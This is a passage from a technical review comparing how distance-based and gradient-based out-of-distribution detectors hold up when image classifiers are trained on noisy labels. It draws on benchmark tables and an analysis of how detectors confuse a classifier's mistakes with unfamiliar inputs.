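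The same ambiguity affects the other comparisons, since the two sets differ in size, in label quality and in whether the network has already seen the images. The results help in choosing which set to use, but they don't measure how much the wrong labels harm the detector at set-up. Measuring that would require correcting the labels on the same training images and setting up the detector again on the same network.

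## How much detection performance does each family lose under label noise?

Both families usually get worse at detecting unfamiliar images after training on wrong labels, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the dataset, the kind of noise and the network. The fullest comparison is the 2024 benchmark by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, which tested both families on the same classifiers. On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, three leading distance-based detectors lost between 6 and 10 AUROC points. GradNorm, the only gradient-based detector in the benchmark, lost 2 points with human labeling errors and 13 with uniform noise, and scored lower than all three in both cases.

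### How the benchmark worked

The benchmark has four sets of clean labels, which cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 with 100 classes, CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and the part of Clothing1M that has both clean and noisy labels. The same images have six sets of real noisy labels, with noise rates from 9% to 40%. For each noisy set, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues made two synthetic sets at the same noise rate, one with uniform noise and one with class-conditional noise. In the class-conditional set, as many labels change from each class to each other class as in the real noisy set, but the affected images are chosen at random. Including the clean sets, there are 22 sets of training labels.

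Three networks were trained from random weights on each label set: a ResNet-18 (a convolutional network), a small transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which combines information from image patches using only fully connected layers. With 22 label sets, three random seeds and two saved checkpoints per training run, this gives 3 × 22 × 3 × 2 = 396 classifiers.

They then ran 20 post-hoc detectors, nine of them distance-based, on every classifier. The seven OOD test sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, satellite images, food, household products such as kettles and toasters, and six ImageNet classes such as cranes and obelisks. The main results give the median AUROC across these sets.

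Even 9% label noise on CIFAR-10 lowers the median AUROC across all classifiers by more than five points compared with clean labels.

### Results on CIFAR-10

For each detector and label set, the benchmark reports the AUROC on the best classifier found. Figures below are percentages, and losses are relative to clean labels.

| Detector | Clean labels | 40% human noise | Loss | 40% uniform noise | Loss |
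|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 96.07 | 86.74 | 9.33 | 89.20 | 6.87 |
| Gram | 94.45 | 88.60 | 5.85 | 87.98 | 6.47 |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.63 | 86.30 | 7.33 | 84.14 | 9.49 |
| MSP | 91.34 | 82.48 | 8.86 | 80.09 | 11.25 |
| GradNorm | 86.22 | 84.11 | 2.11 | 72.88 | 13.34 |

GradNorm loses the least of these five under human noise, but it performs worst of the five when the labels are correct. With 40% of the labels wrong, Mahalanobis still does slightly better than GradNorm with perfect labels. Under uniform noise, GradNorm loses the most of the five and drops to 73%.

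Someone choosing a detector for a classifier trained on noisy labels should look mainly at how well each detector performs under label noise. The drop in performance caused by the noise matters more to someone deciding whether to pay for relabelling.

Uniform noise also causes large losses in detectors that don't use gradients. Energy, which uses only the logits, fell from 91.3% to 77.4%, a slightly larger drop than GradNorm's. GradNorm's score partly measures confidence, so it is not surprising that its performance drops along with that of detectors that rely on confidence or logits.

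When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ranked the 20 detectors by their total over all 22 label sets, the top six were all distance-based: Gram, Mahalanobis, ViM, the Mahalanobis ensemble, nearest neighbours and relative Mahalanobis. GradNorm came 19th. But OpenMax and KL Matching, which are also distance-based, came only 16th and 18th. Both compare the classifier's outputs, whereas the top six all use its features.

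SHE ranked only 11th even though it uses features. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest two reasons. SHE reduces each class to a mean, which may be too crude when training on noisy labels has spread the features out. It also computes that mean only from correctly classified images, which may be scarce if the classifier is inaccurate.

### CIFAR-100 and Clothing1M

The pattern is less clear on the other datasets. The values are again best-case AUROCs, and CIFAR-100 refers to the 100-class version. The real label noise in Clothing1M comes from automatic labelling.

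| Detector | CIFAR-100, clean | 40% human | 40% uniform | Clothing1M, clean | 38% real | 38% uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 80.10 | 74.96 | 73.49 | 87.12 | 90.98 | 92.38 |
| Gram | 82.93 | 76.31 | 82.64 | 91.04 | 89.07 | 95.37 |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.29 | 75.67 | 71.35 | 85.32 | 85.50 | 80.87 |
| MSP | 79.85 | 70.92 | 66.92 | 77.57 | 66.02 | 73.89 |
| GradNorm | 70.95 | 65.65 | 63.29 | 79.71 | 75.32 | 77.52 |

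On CIFAR-100, GradNorm scores about 9 points below Mahalanobis with clean labels and roughly as far below with noisy ones. Nearest neighbours loses more than GradNorm under either kind of noise but still scores 8 to 10 points higher.

Mahalanobis apparently improves on Clothing1M when the labels are wrong. Digits, satellite images and food may look so unlike photographs of clothing that the detector can recognise them without using the differences between a jacket and a hoodie, so wrong labels would do little harm. That could explain the lack of a loss, but not the gain. Some of the gain may be chance, because each figure comes from the best of several classifiers.

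Averaging over all four image collections, each at its highest noise rate, gives a steadier comparison. With real noise, GradNorm loses 3.7 points, compared with 2.9 for Mahalanobis, 4.1 for Gram, 6.1 for nearest neighbours and 9.9 for MSP. With uniform noise, GradNorm loses 6.3, Mahalanobis 2.0, Gram 1.3, nearest neighbours 8.6 and MSP 9.6. GradNorm's losses are therefore similar to those of the distance-based detectors, but its detection performance is lower. With real noise, it averages 72.8%, about the same as MSP, while the three distance-based detectors average between 80% and 84%.

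### How much do the best-case figures show?

Each best-case figure is the highest of 18 results, one for each combination of architecture, seed and checkpoint. Nobody could select a classifier this way without already having the OOD test images. The clean and noisy figures for one detector may come from different architectures, so their difference doesn't measure the effect of wrong labels on any particular network. Taking the maximum also favours detectors whose performance varies a lot between classifiers.

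Some of the results do not look like effects of label noise. GradNorm's AUROC on CIFAR-10 rises from 79.6% to 81.7% to 84.1% as human noise increases from 9% to 17% to 40%, and Mahalanobis gets 87.9%, 92.4% and 86.7% at the same noise levels. More wrong labels are unlikely to help a detector, so differences of four or five points between individual cells may mean very little. GradNorm's loss of only 2 points at 40% human noise is hard to trust because it lost almost 7 at 9%.

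The choice of average matters too. A median over seven OOD sets is the fourth-highest result, so it doesn't show how badly a detector does on its three worst sets. In their supplement, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues repeat the analysis with the mean. GradNorm's 84.11% at 40% human noise becomes 79.10%. These are the losses on CIFAR-10, in AUROC points:

| Detector | Human noise, median | Human noise, mean | Uniform noise, median | Uniform noise, mean |
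|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 9.3 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Gram | 5.9 | 10.9 | 6.5 | 10.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 7.3 | 8.2 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| MSP | 8.9 | 7.5 | 11.3 | 9.6 |
| GradNorm | 2.1 | 6.4 | 13.3 | 10.7 |

By the mean, GradNorm still loses the least under human noise, but by a margin of only 0.6 points. Under uniform noise, Gram loses slightly more than GradNorm. Gram's median AUROC under human noise is 88.6%, but its mean is 80.3%, which suggests that it does very well on most of the OOD sets and poorly on a few. Its results do vary particularly widely between OOD sets, as do those of the Mahalanobis ensemble.

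GradNorm's apparent robustness to human noise mostly disappears when results are summarised by the mean. It still performs worse than Mahalanobis, Gram and nearest neighbours with clean labels, human noise and uniform noise, though it trails Gram by only about one point under human noise.

Label noise also tends to reduce detection performance most on the OOD sets that are easiest with clean labels, which narrows the gap between easy and hard sets. The ImageNet classes and household products were the hardest overall, while satellite images, house numbers and digits tended to be easier. A test that uses only house numbers could therefore overstate how much label noise reduces detection performance on harder images.

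### Why uniform noise usually hurts more

At equal noise rates, the type of label noise made no clear difference to classification accuracy but did affect OOD detection. For most detectors, real noise reduced detection performance less than synthetic noise did, and uniform noise reduced it the most.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that uniform noise has no pattern for the network to learn, so it lowers confidence on all ID images instead of only the error-prone ones.

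Class-conditional noise confuses the same classes as human noise but affects random images. On CIFAR-10 at 40% noise, GradNorm's mean AUROC was 79.1% with human noise, 75.1% with class-conditional noise and 74.8% with uniform noise. If the difference is real, most of the advantage of human noise must come from which images people mislabel. People tend to mislabel ambiguous images, and training on a blurry truck labeled "automobile" probably distorts the features less than training on a clear truck labeled "frog".

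This account fits some detectors much better than others. The benchmark has six pairs of label sets, each with one set of real noise and one of uniform noise at the same rate. By best-case median, AUROC was higher under real noise in all six pairs for relative Mahalanobis, in five for MSP and energy, in four for nearest neighbours and GradNorm, and in only two for Mahalanobis, ViM and Gram.

The contrast between the two Mahalanobis scores is expected, because uniform noise distorts class statistics only in the directions that separate the classes, and relative Mahalanobis depends more on those directions. But six pairs is a small sample, and each figure has the weaknesses of a best-case result.

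Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend uniform noise as a worst-case test, partly because it is easy to add to any dataset. This seems sensible for scores based on confidence or logits. For Mahalanobis, ViM and Gram, uniform noise may not be the worst case, so it is worth also testing with human labels.

### What early stopping changes

For each training run, the benchmark saves an early checkpoint when accuracy on clean validation images is highest and a last checkpoint after training has converged. The last checkpoint comes after 100 passes through the data for the ResNet-18, 300 for the transformer and 500 for the MLP-Mixer.

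Almost all the detectors did better on the early checkpoint. That fits the tendency of networks to memorise wrong labels late in training.

Detectors still lose performance under label noise when training is stopped early. For the same drop in accuracy, detection can fall faster on early checkpoints than on late ones. This effect is strongest for temperature scaling, which rescales the logits to make the classifier's confidence more accurate before computing MSP.

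Label noise also makes accuracy a worse predictor of detection performance for every detector except nearest neighbours and relative Mahalanobis. Early stopping has a similar effect. A checkpoint with good validation accuracy is a reasonable choice, but you can't tell from its accuracy how well the detector will work.

The choice of early checkpoint also depends on clean validation labels. If the validation labels are as noisy as the training labels, early stopping might select a worse checkpoint and help less.

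### Gram and the Mahalanobis ensemble depend on the architecture

Gram and the Mahalanobis ensemble are the only detectors in the benchmark that combine features from many depths of the network. At their best, they lose unusually little detection performance as noise reduces accuracy. This makes sense if memorised errors mainly affect the later layers.

But they achieved their best results on the ResNet-18. On the transformer and the MLP-Mixer, their AUROC was often below 50%, which is worse than guessing. These failures don't appear in the best-case tables because the best result can always come from the ResNet. The performance of scores based on logits or softmax probabilities did not visibly depend on the architecture.

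Humblot-Renaux and colleagues don't know whether the cause is the type of layer, the number of features or something else. Their configuration may also contribute, because they gave every layer a weight of 1 in both methods, so a layer that produces misleading scores counts as much as a useful one. The original Mahalanobis ensemble instead learns its weights from validation images.

Transformers in general may not be the problem. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran the same implementation of Gram on four larger vision transformers trained on ImageNet and found that it held up comparatively well. They added no label noise, but anyone planning to use Gram on a classifier trained with noisy labels should test it on that classifier's architecture first.

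### Does ImageNet pre-training prevent the loss?

In practice, people often start from a network pre-trained on a large dataset, and the OOD inputs may look very similar to the in-distribution ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested this situation with ResNet-50 networks pre-trained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned each network on half the classes in a dataset of bird species or aircraft models, and used the remaining classes as OOD data, grouped into three levels of difficulty. They added uniform label noise because real noisy labels weren't available.

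Pre-training didn't prevent the damage. More label noise pulled AUROC towards 50%, and so did more difficult OOD classes. All 20 detectors got worse.

This experiment has no matching networks trained from scratch, so it doesn't show how much pre-training helps. The main results also pool all 20 detectors, so they don't show whether distance-based detectors kept their lead over GradNorm. A new bird species may differ from known ones only in small details of plumage, so detecting it is much harder for a distance-based detector than telling a shirt from a satellite image.

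### Later tests with noisy labels

Later studies have tested each family under label noise, but not both on the same classifiers. Al Azad and Ibrahim compared several distance-based and output-based detectors in 2025, using DenseNet-101 networks trained on CIFAR-10. These are AUROCs averaged over their OOD sets:

| Detector | Clean labels | 40% human noise | 50% uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 95.8% | 92.9% | 88.4% |
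| Energy | 92.0% | 87.8% | 71.0% |
| MSP | 90.1% | 85.5% | 74.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 82.9% | 80.6% | 80.7% |

Mahalanobis loses only about 2 points under either kind of noise, while energy loses 21 and MSP almost 16 under uniform noise. Both distance-based detectors are more robust than the two output-based ones, as in the 2024 benchmark. In that benchmark Mahalanobis started slightly ahead of nearest neighbours, but here it starts 13 points behind, so its small loss doesn't by itself make it a good choice. The same is true of GradNorm.

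The comparison isn't entirely even, because nearest neighbours used a network with supervised contrastive training, while MSP and energy used ordinary cross-entropy. SNN, another neighbour-based detector, is a better match because Al Azad and Ibrahim ran it with cross-entropy training. Its score fell from 95.5% with clean labels to 84.1% with 50% uniform noise, a larger loss than for nearest neighbours but a smaller one than for MSP or energy.

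The study also includes SSD+ and CIDER, which rely more heavily on labels and so might be especially sensitive to noise. Its results can't show whether they are, because both methods had an FPR95 of about 98–99% on CIFAR-10 even with clean labels. SSD+ had an FPR95 of 16.5% in an earlier CIFAR-10 test, so something other than label noise probably went wrong.

Seleznova and colleagues tested their gradient-based detector, GradPCA, on VGG16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with randomly corrupted labels:

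| Noise level | Test accuracy | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 86.5% | 63.7% |
| 10% | 80% | 82.0% | 70.3% |
| 20% | 72% | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| 30% | 63% | 70.8% | 83.1% |

GradPCA loses 10 points at 20% noise. This is broadly similar to GradNorm's loss of 9 points at 17% uniform noise in the 2024 benchmark, though the networks and OOD sets differ. GradPCA's performance falls steadily as noise increases, unlike GradNorm's.

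Random label errors should barely affect GradPCA's set-up, so a loss this large probably comes mostly from changes to the trained network. Correcting the labels only at set-up might not recover much. Seleznova and colleagues didn't run a distance-based detector in this experiment, so we can't tell from it whether one would have lost less on the same networks.

The most recent benchmark in this area, by Mao and colleagues, covers classifiers trained with noise-robust methods. Its main score is energy, and none of the additional scores checked, including Mahalanobis and a ViM-style score, beat energy in representative tests. It doesn't include a gradient-based detector of the kind discussed here, so the 2024 benchmark remains the main direct comparison of the two families, with a single 2021 method representing the gradient family.

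### How architecture and training reorder the families with clean labels

Other recent studies show that the ranking of detectors can change with the network even without added label noise. The 2024 ranking may therefore not hold for other networks, since it comes mostly from small networks trained from scratch.

Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet and differing only in training method, using eight OOD sets. The choice of detector on its own explained 7% of the variation in AUROC, the choice of network on its own explained 10%, and the particular pairing of the two explained 21%. A detector's average performance is therefore a fairly weak guide to how it will do on a particular network.

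GradNorm was one of the weaker detectors overall, and its result on the standard ResNet-50 was among its best. Krumpl and colleagues think this suggests that such detectors are overspecialised to standard training. Gram had the second-best average rank, and its AUROC averaged only 1.7 points lower on the other networks than on the standard one. Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors such as nearest neighbours, Gram and relative Mahalanobis for networks with unusual training. Label noise also changes a network's features, so their results give some reason to expect these detectors to work better under it, but they didn't test that.

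These results also help explain why accuracy and detection often fall together under label noise. More accurate networks tended to detect OOD images better up to the accuracy of the standard network (76%), but above that the relationship was slightly negative. Networks trained on noisy labels usually have accuracies in the lower range.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* gives the strongest evidence for GradNorm. It compares a VGG-13 convolutional network trained from scratch with a pre-trained vision transformer fine-tuned on the same data. The datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 with its 100 classes or its broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet. On the convolutional network, detectors that use neighbours, class means or distances to decision boundaries did best on the less familiar OOD sets. On the transformer, GradNorm was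 consistently among the best detectors for near, intermediate and far OOD images.

The other consistent leader on the transformer was distance-based in the sense used here, so the result doesn't favor gradients over distances. This method uses a reconstruction error based on kernel principal component analysis, which measures how far an image's features lie from the main patterns in the training features. GradNorm's result was also partly due to an extra step that first projects the features onto the main directions of the predicted class.

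The proposed explanation is neural collapse. The convolutional network had tighter classes whose means matched the last layer's weights well, which suits detectors that compare an image with a class mean. The transformer had looser classes, so those means were less informative. Label noise also loosens the classes, but GradNorm stayed near the bottom of the 2024 benchmark's overall ranking, so weak collapse is probably not enough by itself to make GradNorm work well.

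This study provides limited evidence about label noise for several reasons. It used the standard labels without adding errors, and it compared OOD images only with correctly classified ID images. It ranked detectors by how many mistakes a system accepts as it accepts more images, not by AUROC. Because the transformer was pre-trained and the convolutional network wasn't, the results can't separate the effect of architecture from that of pre-training.

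GradNorm performed worse than chance on two ImageNet-trained transformers, so its success doesn't extend to all transformers. Feature length may be part of the reason, because Müller and Hein found that natural OOD images tended to have *longer* feature vectors than ImageNet images in their tests.

The original Mahalanobis score strongly tracked feature length in a ConvNeXt and a CLIP-pretrained transformer, as it did in SwinV2. It did not in a transformer from the AugReg family, which is trained with heavy augmentation and regularisation, and there the score detected OOD images well without normalisation. The best detector can therefore differ between two transformers even without label noise, so a fair test of noise would have to compare clean and noisy labels on each transformer separately.

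## Can detectors tell a classifier's mistakes from unfamiliar inputs?

Most detectors struggle to tell misclassified in-distribution (ID) images from OOD ones, and often give both about the same score. Label noise makes ID errors more common, so it can lower a detector's overall AUROC even if the detector gets no worse on either correctly or wrongly classified images. A few distance-based detectors are modestly better at separating ID errors from OOD images.

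### Splitting AUROC by whether the classifier is right

AUROC compares random pairs of ID and OOD images. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$, it gets the ID image in a pair right with probability $a$ and wrong with probability $1-a$. The overall AUROC is therefore a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{all}}=a\,A_{\text{correct}}+(1-a)\,A_{\text{error}}$$

Here $A_{\text{correct}}$ compares only correctly classified ID images with OOD images, and $A_{\text{error}}$ compares only ID errors with them. Suppose a detector gets 95% on the correct images and 50%, or chance, on the errors:

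| Classifier accuracy | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|
| 95% | 92.75% |
| 80% | 86% |
| 60% | 77% |

The detector's performance on each group is the same in all three rows. Overall AUROC falls by almost 16 points only because the test set contains more errors.

Real results follow the formula exactly. Cen, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil Is in the Wrongly-Classified Samples*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with the standard labels and used Tiny ImageNet as the OOD set. The network's accuracy was 73.28%. MSP had an AUROC of 84.69% on correctly classified images and 50.64% on errors, which combine to give the 75.59% they report overall. (The formula also works for averages over several OOD sets, but not for medians, so it can't be applied directly to the main tables of the 2024 benchmark.)

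FPR95 is affected even more. A detector that accepts 95% of ID images can reject only 5% of them. If the classifier gets 40% of ID images wrong, the detector accepts at least 87.5% of those errors, even if every ID image it rejects is an error. If OOD images have the same score distribution as the errors, FPR95 is also at least 87.5%. With a classifier error rate of 10%, the minimum is 50%.

### Which detectors can separate the two?

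Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured $A_{\text{error}}$ for all 20 detectors in their benchmark, on classifiers trained with clean and noisy labels. The median for MSP was around 50%, however accurate the classifier was. Only Gram, Mahalanobis, ViM and the Mahalanobis ensemble reached a median of 60%. No other detector, including GradNorm, exceeded 55%.

Using distances in feature space isn't enough to make a detector good at this. All four of the better detectors use them, with ViM also adding energy, but nearest neighbours and relative Mahalanobis use them too and stayed at or below 55%.

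The four successful detectors may do better because they are more sensitive to parts of an image that have little to do with its class. Mahalanobis and ViM respond to features outside the main directions of variation, and Gram and the Mahalanobis ensemble use earlier layers. When the classifier mistakes a truck for an automobile, the image is still an ordinary photograph of a vehicle, and these detectors may detect that. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts much of the information unrelated to class, and nearest neighbours gives it little weight.

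This is a guess, but another result from the same benchmark fits it. When the OOD images were new bird species or aircraft models that looked much like the known ones, all 20 detectors separated them poorly from ID errors. An advantage that depends on visual style would disappear there.

### Are they really error detectors?

Because many detectors give low scores to misclassified images, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tested them at failure detection, the task of picking out the classifier's errors on ID images. They compared each detector's AUROC on this task with its overall AUROC for OOD detection.

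Most detectors, including GradNorm and MSP, were consistently better at finding the classifier's errors than at finding OOD images. Nearest neighbours was also better at finding errors, though less consistently. Mahalanobis, its ensemble and Gram were better at finding OOD images, and ViM showed no clear difference. For most detectors, the gap between the two tasks was already clear with clean labels, and label noise widened it.

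This doesn't make GradNorm a good error detector, because a detector can score higher at finding errors than at finding OOD images simply by confusing the two. Suppose a detector gives errors the same distribution of scores as OOD images. Its AUROC for separating correct images from errors then equals $A_{\text{correct}}$, while its overall OOD AUROC is $a\,A_{\text{correct}}+(1-a)/2$, which is always lower if $A_{\text{correct}}$ is above 50% and the classifier makes any mistakes. In the example above, the two would be 95% and 77% at 60% accuracy.

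GradNorm's formula suggests why it behaves this way. Its output factor is small for any uncertain prediction, whether the image is unfamiliar or is a truck that looks a lot like an automobile. The feature factor would have to separate the two cases, and on these classifiers it evidently didn't do so reliably.

### Why accuracy and detection rise together

Earlier research on clean labels found that more accurate classifiers tend to detect OOD images better, and some of it recommended improving the classifier to improve detection. The decomposition explains much of this relationship. Each percentage point of accuracy gained raises overall AUROC by $(A_{\text{correct}}-A_{\text{error}})/100$ percentage points, even if $A_{\text{correct}}$ and $A_{\text{error}}$ stay the same. The gain is 0.45 points when these values are 95% and 50%, but only 0.15 points when they are 85% and 70%.

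Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found the predicted pattern. Accuracy correlated most strongly with overall AUROC for MSP, which does well on correctly classified images but no better than chance on misclassified ones. The correlation was weakest for the Mahalanobis ensemble, Mahalanobis and Gram. For every detector, $A_{\text{error}}$ had at most a weak correlation with accuracy (below 0.2), so detectors were hardly any better at telling mistakes from unfamiliar inputs when the classifier was more accurate.

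Cen and colleagues improved their CIFAR-100 classifier with data augmentation and longer training, which raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 73.3% and the overall AUROC of MSP from 68.6% to 75.6%. If $A_{\text{correct}}$ and $A_{\text{error}}$ had stayed at their original values, the higher accuracy alone would have raised AUROC to 73.1%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from fewer errors in the test set, and the rest came mostly from better separation of correct images from OOD ones.

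A detector whose performance correlates weakly with classifier accuracy can still be poor. An AUROC of 60% on both groups, for example, would be unaffected by the error rate but still low. GradNorm had the fifth-weakest correlation of the 20 detectors and came second to last in the overall ranking.

Mao and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.71 across their benchmark of noise-robust training methods. This makes accuracy look like a useful guide, but it leaves room for large exceptions, so accuracy is not reliable for any particular classifier.

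### Uncertainty collapse

Mao and colleagues argue that training on noisy labels moves low-confidence ID errors into the region where OOD inputs lie, both in the detector's scores and in the network's features. They call this uncertainty collapse.

To locate the problem, they divide test images into five groups. One contains the OOD images. The other four contain ID images, split by whether the classifier is right and by whether its softmax confidence is above or below the median. They then use the energy score to compare the ID groups with far-OOD images. Two of their seven noise settings show how much the results vary (they didn't calculate AUROC for the confident correct images):

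| ID group | CIFAR-10, 20% noise: share of ID images | AUROC | CIFAR-100, 50% noise: share of ID images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, high confidence | 49.8% | – | 25.4% | – |
| Correct, low confidence | 46.2% | 80% | 7.0% | 30% |
| Wrong, high confidence | 0.2% | 90% | 24.6% | 50% |
| Wrong, low confidence | 3.9% | 50% | 43.0% | 20% |

The CIFAR-10 results fit the theory well. Nearly all the classifier's errors have low confidence, and the energy score can't distinguish them from OOD images, although it distinguishes correctly classified low-confidence images from OOD images reasonably well.

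The CIFAR-100 results fit less well. An AUROC below 50% means that the detector usually scores OOD images as more familiar than the ID images in that group, and this happens even when the ID images are correctly classified. This looks more like a general failure of the detector than a specific problem with the classifier's mistakes.

These CIFAR-100 figures also conflict with the main benchmark. They imply that 67.6% of the ID images were misclassified, but the least accurate method in the main benchmark had an error rate of 41.6% in the same setting. The AUROCs don't match either. Even if the detector were perfect on the confident correct images, the decomposition would give an overall AUROC of about 48%, or 52% allowing for rounding, while the lowest far-OOD AUROC in the main results for that setting was 56.6%. Differences in how the OOD sets were combined might explain some of the AUROC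 mismatch, but not the difference in error rates. Three of the other six settings also have higher error rates in this breakdown than for any method in the main results. The CIFAR-10 results at 20% and 50% noise don't have this problem and are probably a better guide.

The most direct evidence that label noise causes the overlap comes from comparing clean and noisy training. For DivideMix, a noise-robust training method, Mao and colleagues report that switching from clean to noisy labels can lower $A_{\text{error}}$ from about 71% to about 50%. The number of ID errors also fell, so more classifier mistakes can't explain the drop.

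### How strong is the evidence for collapse?

Part of the overlap in the five-group breakdown comes from how the groups are defined. Suppose a detector has an overall AUROC of 80%, and the half of the ID images with the highest scores has an AUROC of 95%. The other half must have an AUROC of 65%, whether or not the classifier gets any of those images wrong. ID images selected for their low scores are always harder to separate from OOD images than the full ID set is.

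Mao and colleagues select images by softmax confidence and then score them by energy, so the effect is weaker than in this example. But images with low confidence usually have low logits too, and the ranking of training methods barely changed when they replaced energy with MSP. A fairer comparison would match each ID error with a correctly classified image of the same confidence. If the error still looked more like an OOD image, the confidence split couldn't explain it.

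The fall from 71% to 50% avoids this problem because it includes all the ID errors, not only those with low confidence. But when a classifier makes fewer mistakes, the remaining ones are probably on harder images, which may have looked unfamiliar to the detector all along. Comparing only images that both networks misclassify would remove this effect. The fall is also a result for only one training method, and most of the benchmark's results come from single training runs.

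Errors and OOD images can overlap just as much without added noise. Cen and colleagues found the $A_{\text{error}}$ of 50.6% for MSP using a classifier trained with the standard CIFAR-100 labels. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found something similar on ImageNet in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Detectors based on logits had an AUROC of only about 60% when separating OOD images from familiar but ambiguous ones, which human annotators had given more than one valid label. Label noise may still make the problem worse.

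#### What the features show

The evidence about features comes from CIFAR-100 with 50% uniform noise, where Mao and colleagues used two measures of how many dimensions each group's features occupy. One is the participation ratio, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal directions. It is high when the variance is spread over many directions. The other is a statistical estimate of intrinsic dimension.

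| Measure | Correct ID images | ID errors | OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 50–69 | 23–30 | 35–42 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 12.6 | 8.8 | 10.8 |

On both measures, the errors score closer to the OOD images than to the correctly classified ones. But this is weak evidence of where the features are, since two groups can have the same number of dimensions and still be far apart. The intrinsic dimension of the OOD images is also slightly closer to that of the correctly classified images than to that of the errors.

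Misclassified images and OOD images differ from correctly classified images in similar directions (the cosine between the two directions is about 0.84). This doesn't prove that the two groups overlap, because one could be much farther from the correctly classified images than the other.

None of these measurements depends on the confidence split, so the selection problem in the five-group breakdown doesn't affect them. They are still partly related to the scores, because logits depend on the features. If errors and OOD images both have low logits, their features must have something in common, perhaps weak alignment with the weights for every class. Some similarity in direction would then be expected even if the groups were easy to separate in other directions.

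Cen and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with clean labels. They found that the features of misclassified ID images were more similar to those of correctly classified ID images than to those of OOD images, and they attributed the overlap to how detectors calculate their scores.

Their other results support this. On a pre-trained ResNet-50 with 86.4% accuracy, the decomposition implies that $A_{\text{error}}$ was about 56% for MSP but 76% for nearest neighbours. Raising the softmax temperature from 1 to 20 before taking the maximum probability increased the implied value for MSP to about 72%. The network was the same in each case, so it contained the information needed to separate many of the errors from OOD images, but ordinary MSP didn't use it.

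These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Mao and colleagues, because noisy training could change the features in a way that clean training doesn't. But showing that would require measuring the features of otherwise identical networks trained on clean and noisy labels.

A method used by Li, Lu and colleagues could help answer this question. They trained a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD features, to estimate how well any detector based on those features could do. The same could be done with ID errors and OOD images. If the linear classifier separated them easily, the problem would be the detector's score. If it failed to separate them only when the features came from a network trained on noisy labels, that would be much stronger evidence that label noise had made the features themselves overlap.

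So far, it seems clear that confidence-based scores do not reliably separate a classifier's errors from OOD inputs. Training on noisy labels plausibly makes this worse, but there is still only fairly weak evidence that it does so by moving the features of misclassified ID inputs towards those of OOD inputs.

### Does it matter if a detector confuses them?

Confusing a classifier's mistakes with unfamiliar inputs may do very little harm if the system should reject both. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out that papers on OOD detection usually say their goal is to prevent a classifier from failing silently, yet the standard test rewards a detector for accepting ID images that the classifier gets wrong. They compared methods from several research fields on detecting many kinds of failure, and the simple softmax baseline, MSP, performed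 best overall.

Cen and colleagues show how much the choice of goal matters. When they kept the same MSP scores but changed the task to accepting only correctly classified images, AUROC rose from 75.6% to 84.9%. The new AUROC is a weighted average of how well MSP separates correctly classified images from OOD images (84.7%) and from errors (85.7%), so it doesn't measure whether MSP can distinguish errors from OOD images.

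A fall in ordinary AUROC under label noise can therefore exaggerate the practical harm. In the first example, the detector's AUROC fell to 77% when the classifier was 60% accurate. If the detector separated correctly classified images from errors as well as it separated them from OOD images, it would still score 95% on the new task. However, a system that rejected every error would refuse to classify 40% of familiar inputs.

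In medical imaging, the same response may suit both misclassified and unfamiliar inputs. Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker note in *Failure detection in medical image classification* that a system can refer detected failures to a human. A radiologist needs to look at a difficult scan whether the classifier has confused two known diseases or encountered one it was not trained on.

The distinction matters when the next step depends on why an input was rejected. *ImageNet-OOD* separates failure detection from new-class detection, which aims to find new kinds of object for data collection and further training. Suppose a system receives 9,000 familiar images and 1,000 from new classes, and its classifier gets 20% of the familiar ones wrong. If the detector flags 80% of both the errors and the new images, it flags 1,440 errors and 800 new images. Even if it never flags a correctly classified image,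 only 36% of the flagged images are new.

Distinguishing a classifier's mistakes from unfamiliar inputs matters more when labels are noisy, because the two problems have different remedies. If the classifier keeps confusing trucks with automobiles, someone should check the training labels, but if it keeps receiving pictures of tractors, it needs a new class. A detector that can't separate the two cases doesn't show which remedy is needed.

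Jaeger and colleagues suggest excluding ID errors when evaluating detection of new classes. This avoids rewarding a detector for accepting mistakes, but it reduces the test to $A_{\text{correct}}$. Under label noise, that would hide the part of the performance loss that comes from the growing number of errors.

### Combining two scores

A system can also use separate scores to detect OOD inputs and mistakes, since the two tasks can call for different methods. *OpenMix* (2023) reports that training with examples of outliers works very well for OOD detection but doesn't help identify misclassified images. On the pre-trained network that Cen and colleagues tested, nearest neighbours was better than MSP at separating correctly classified images from OOD ones (94.9% against 90.6%) but worse at separating them from misclassified ones (83.1% against 89.6%).

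Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, developed a way to evaluate such pairs of scores. The system accepts an image only if both scores are above their thresholds. Accepting either an OOD image or an ID error counts as a mistake. One of their measures, DS-AURC, is the share of accepted images that are mistakes, averaged over levels of coverage (the share of ID images accepted). Lower is better. AURC is the equivalent measure for a single score.

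These are their results with far-OOD images, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and a vision transformer on ImageNet. Each pair uses MSP to detect errors:

| OOD detector | CIFAR-100, alone | CIFAR-100, paired with MSP | ImageNet, paired with MSP |
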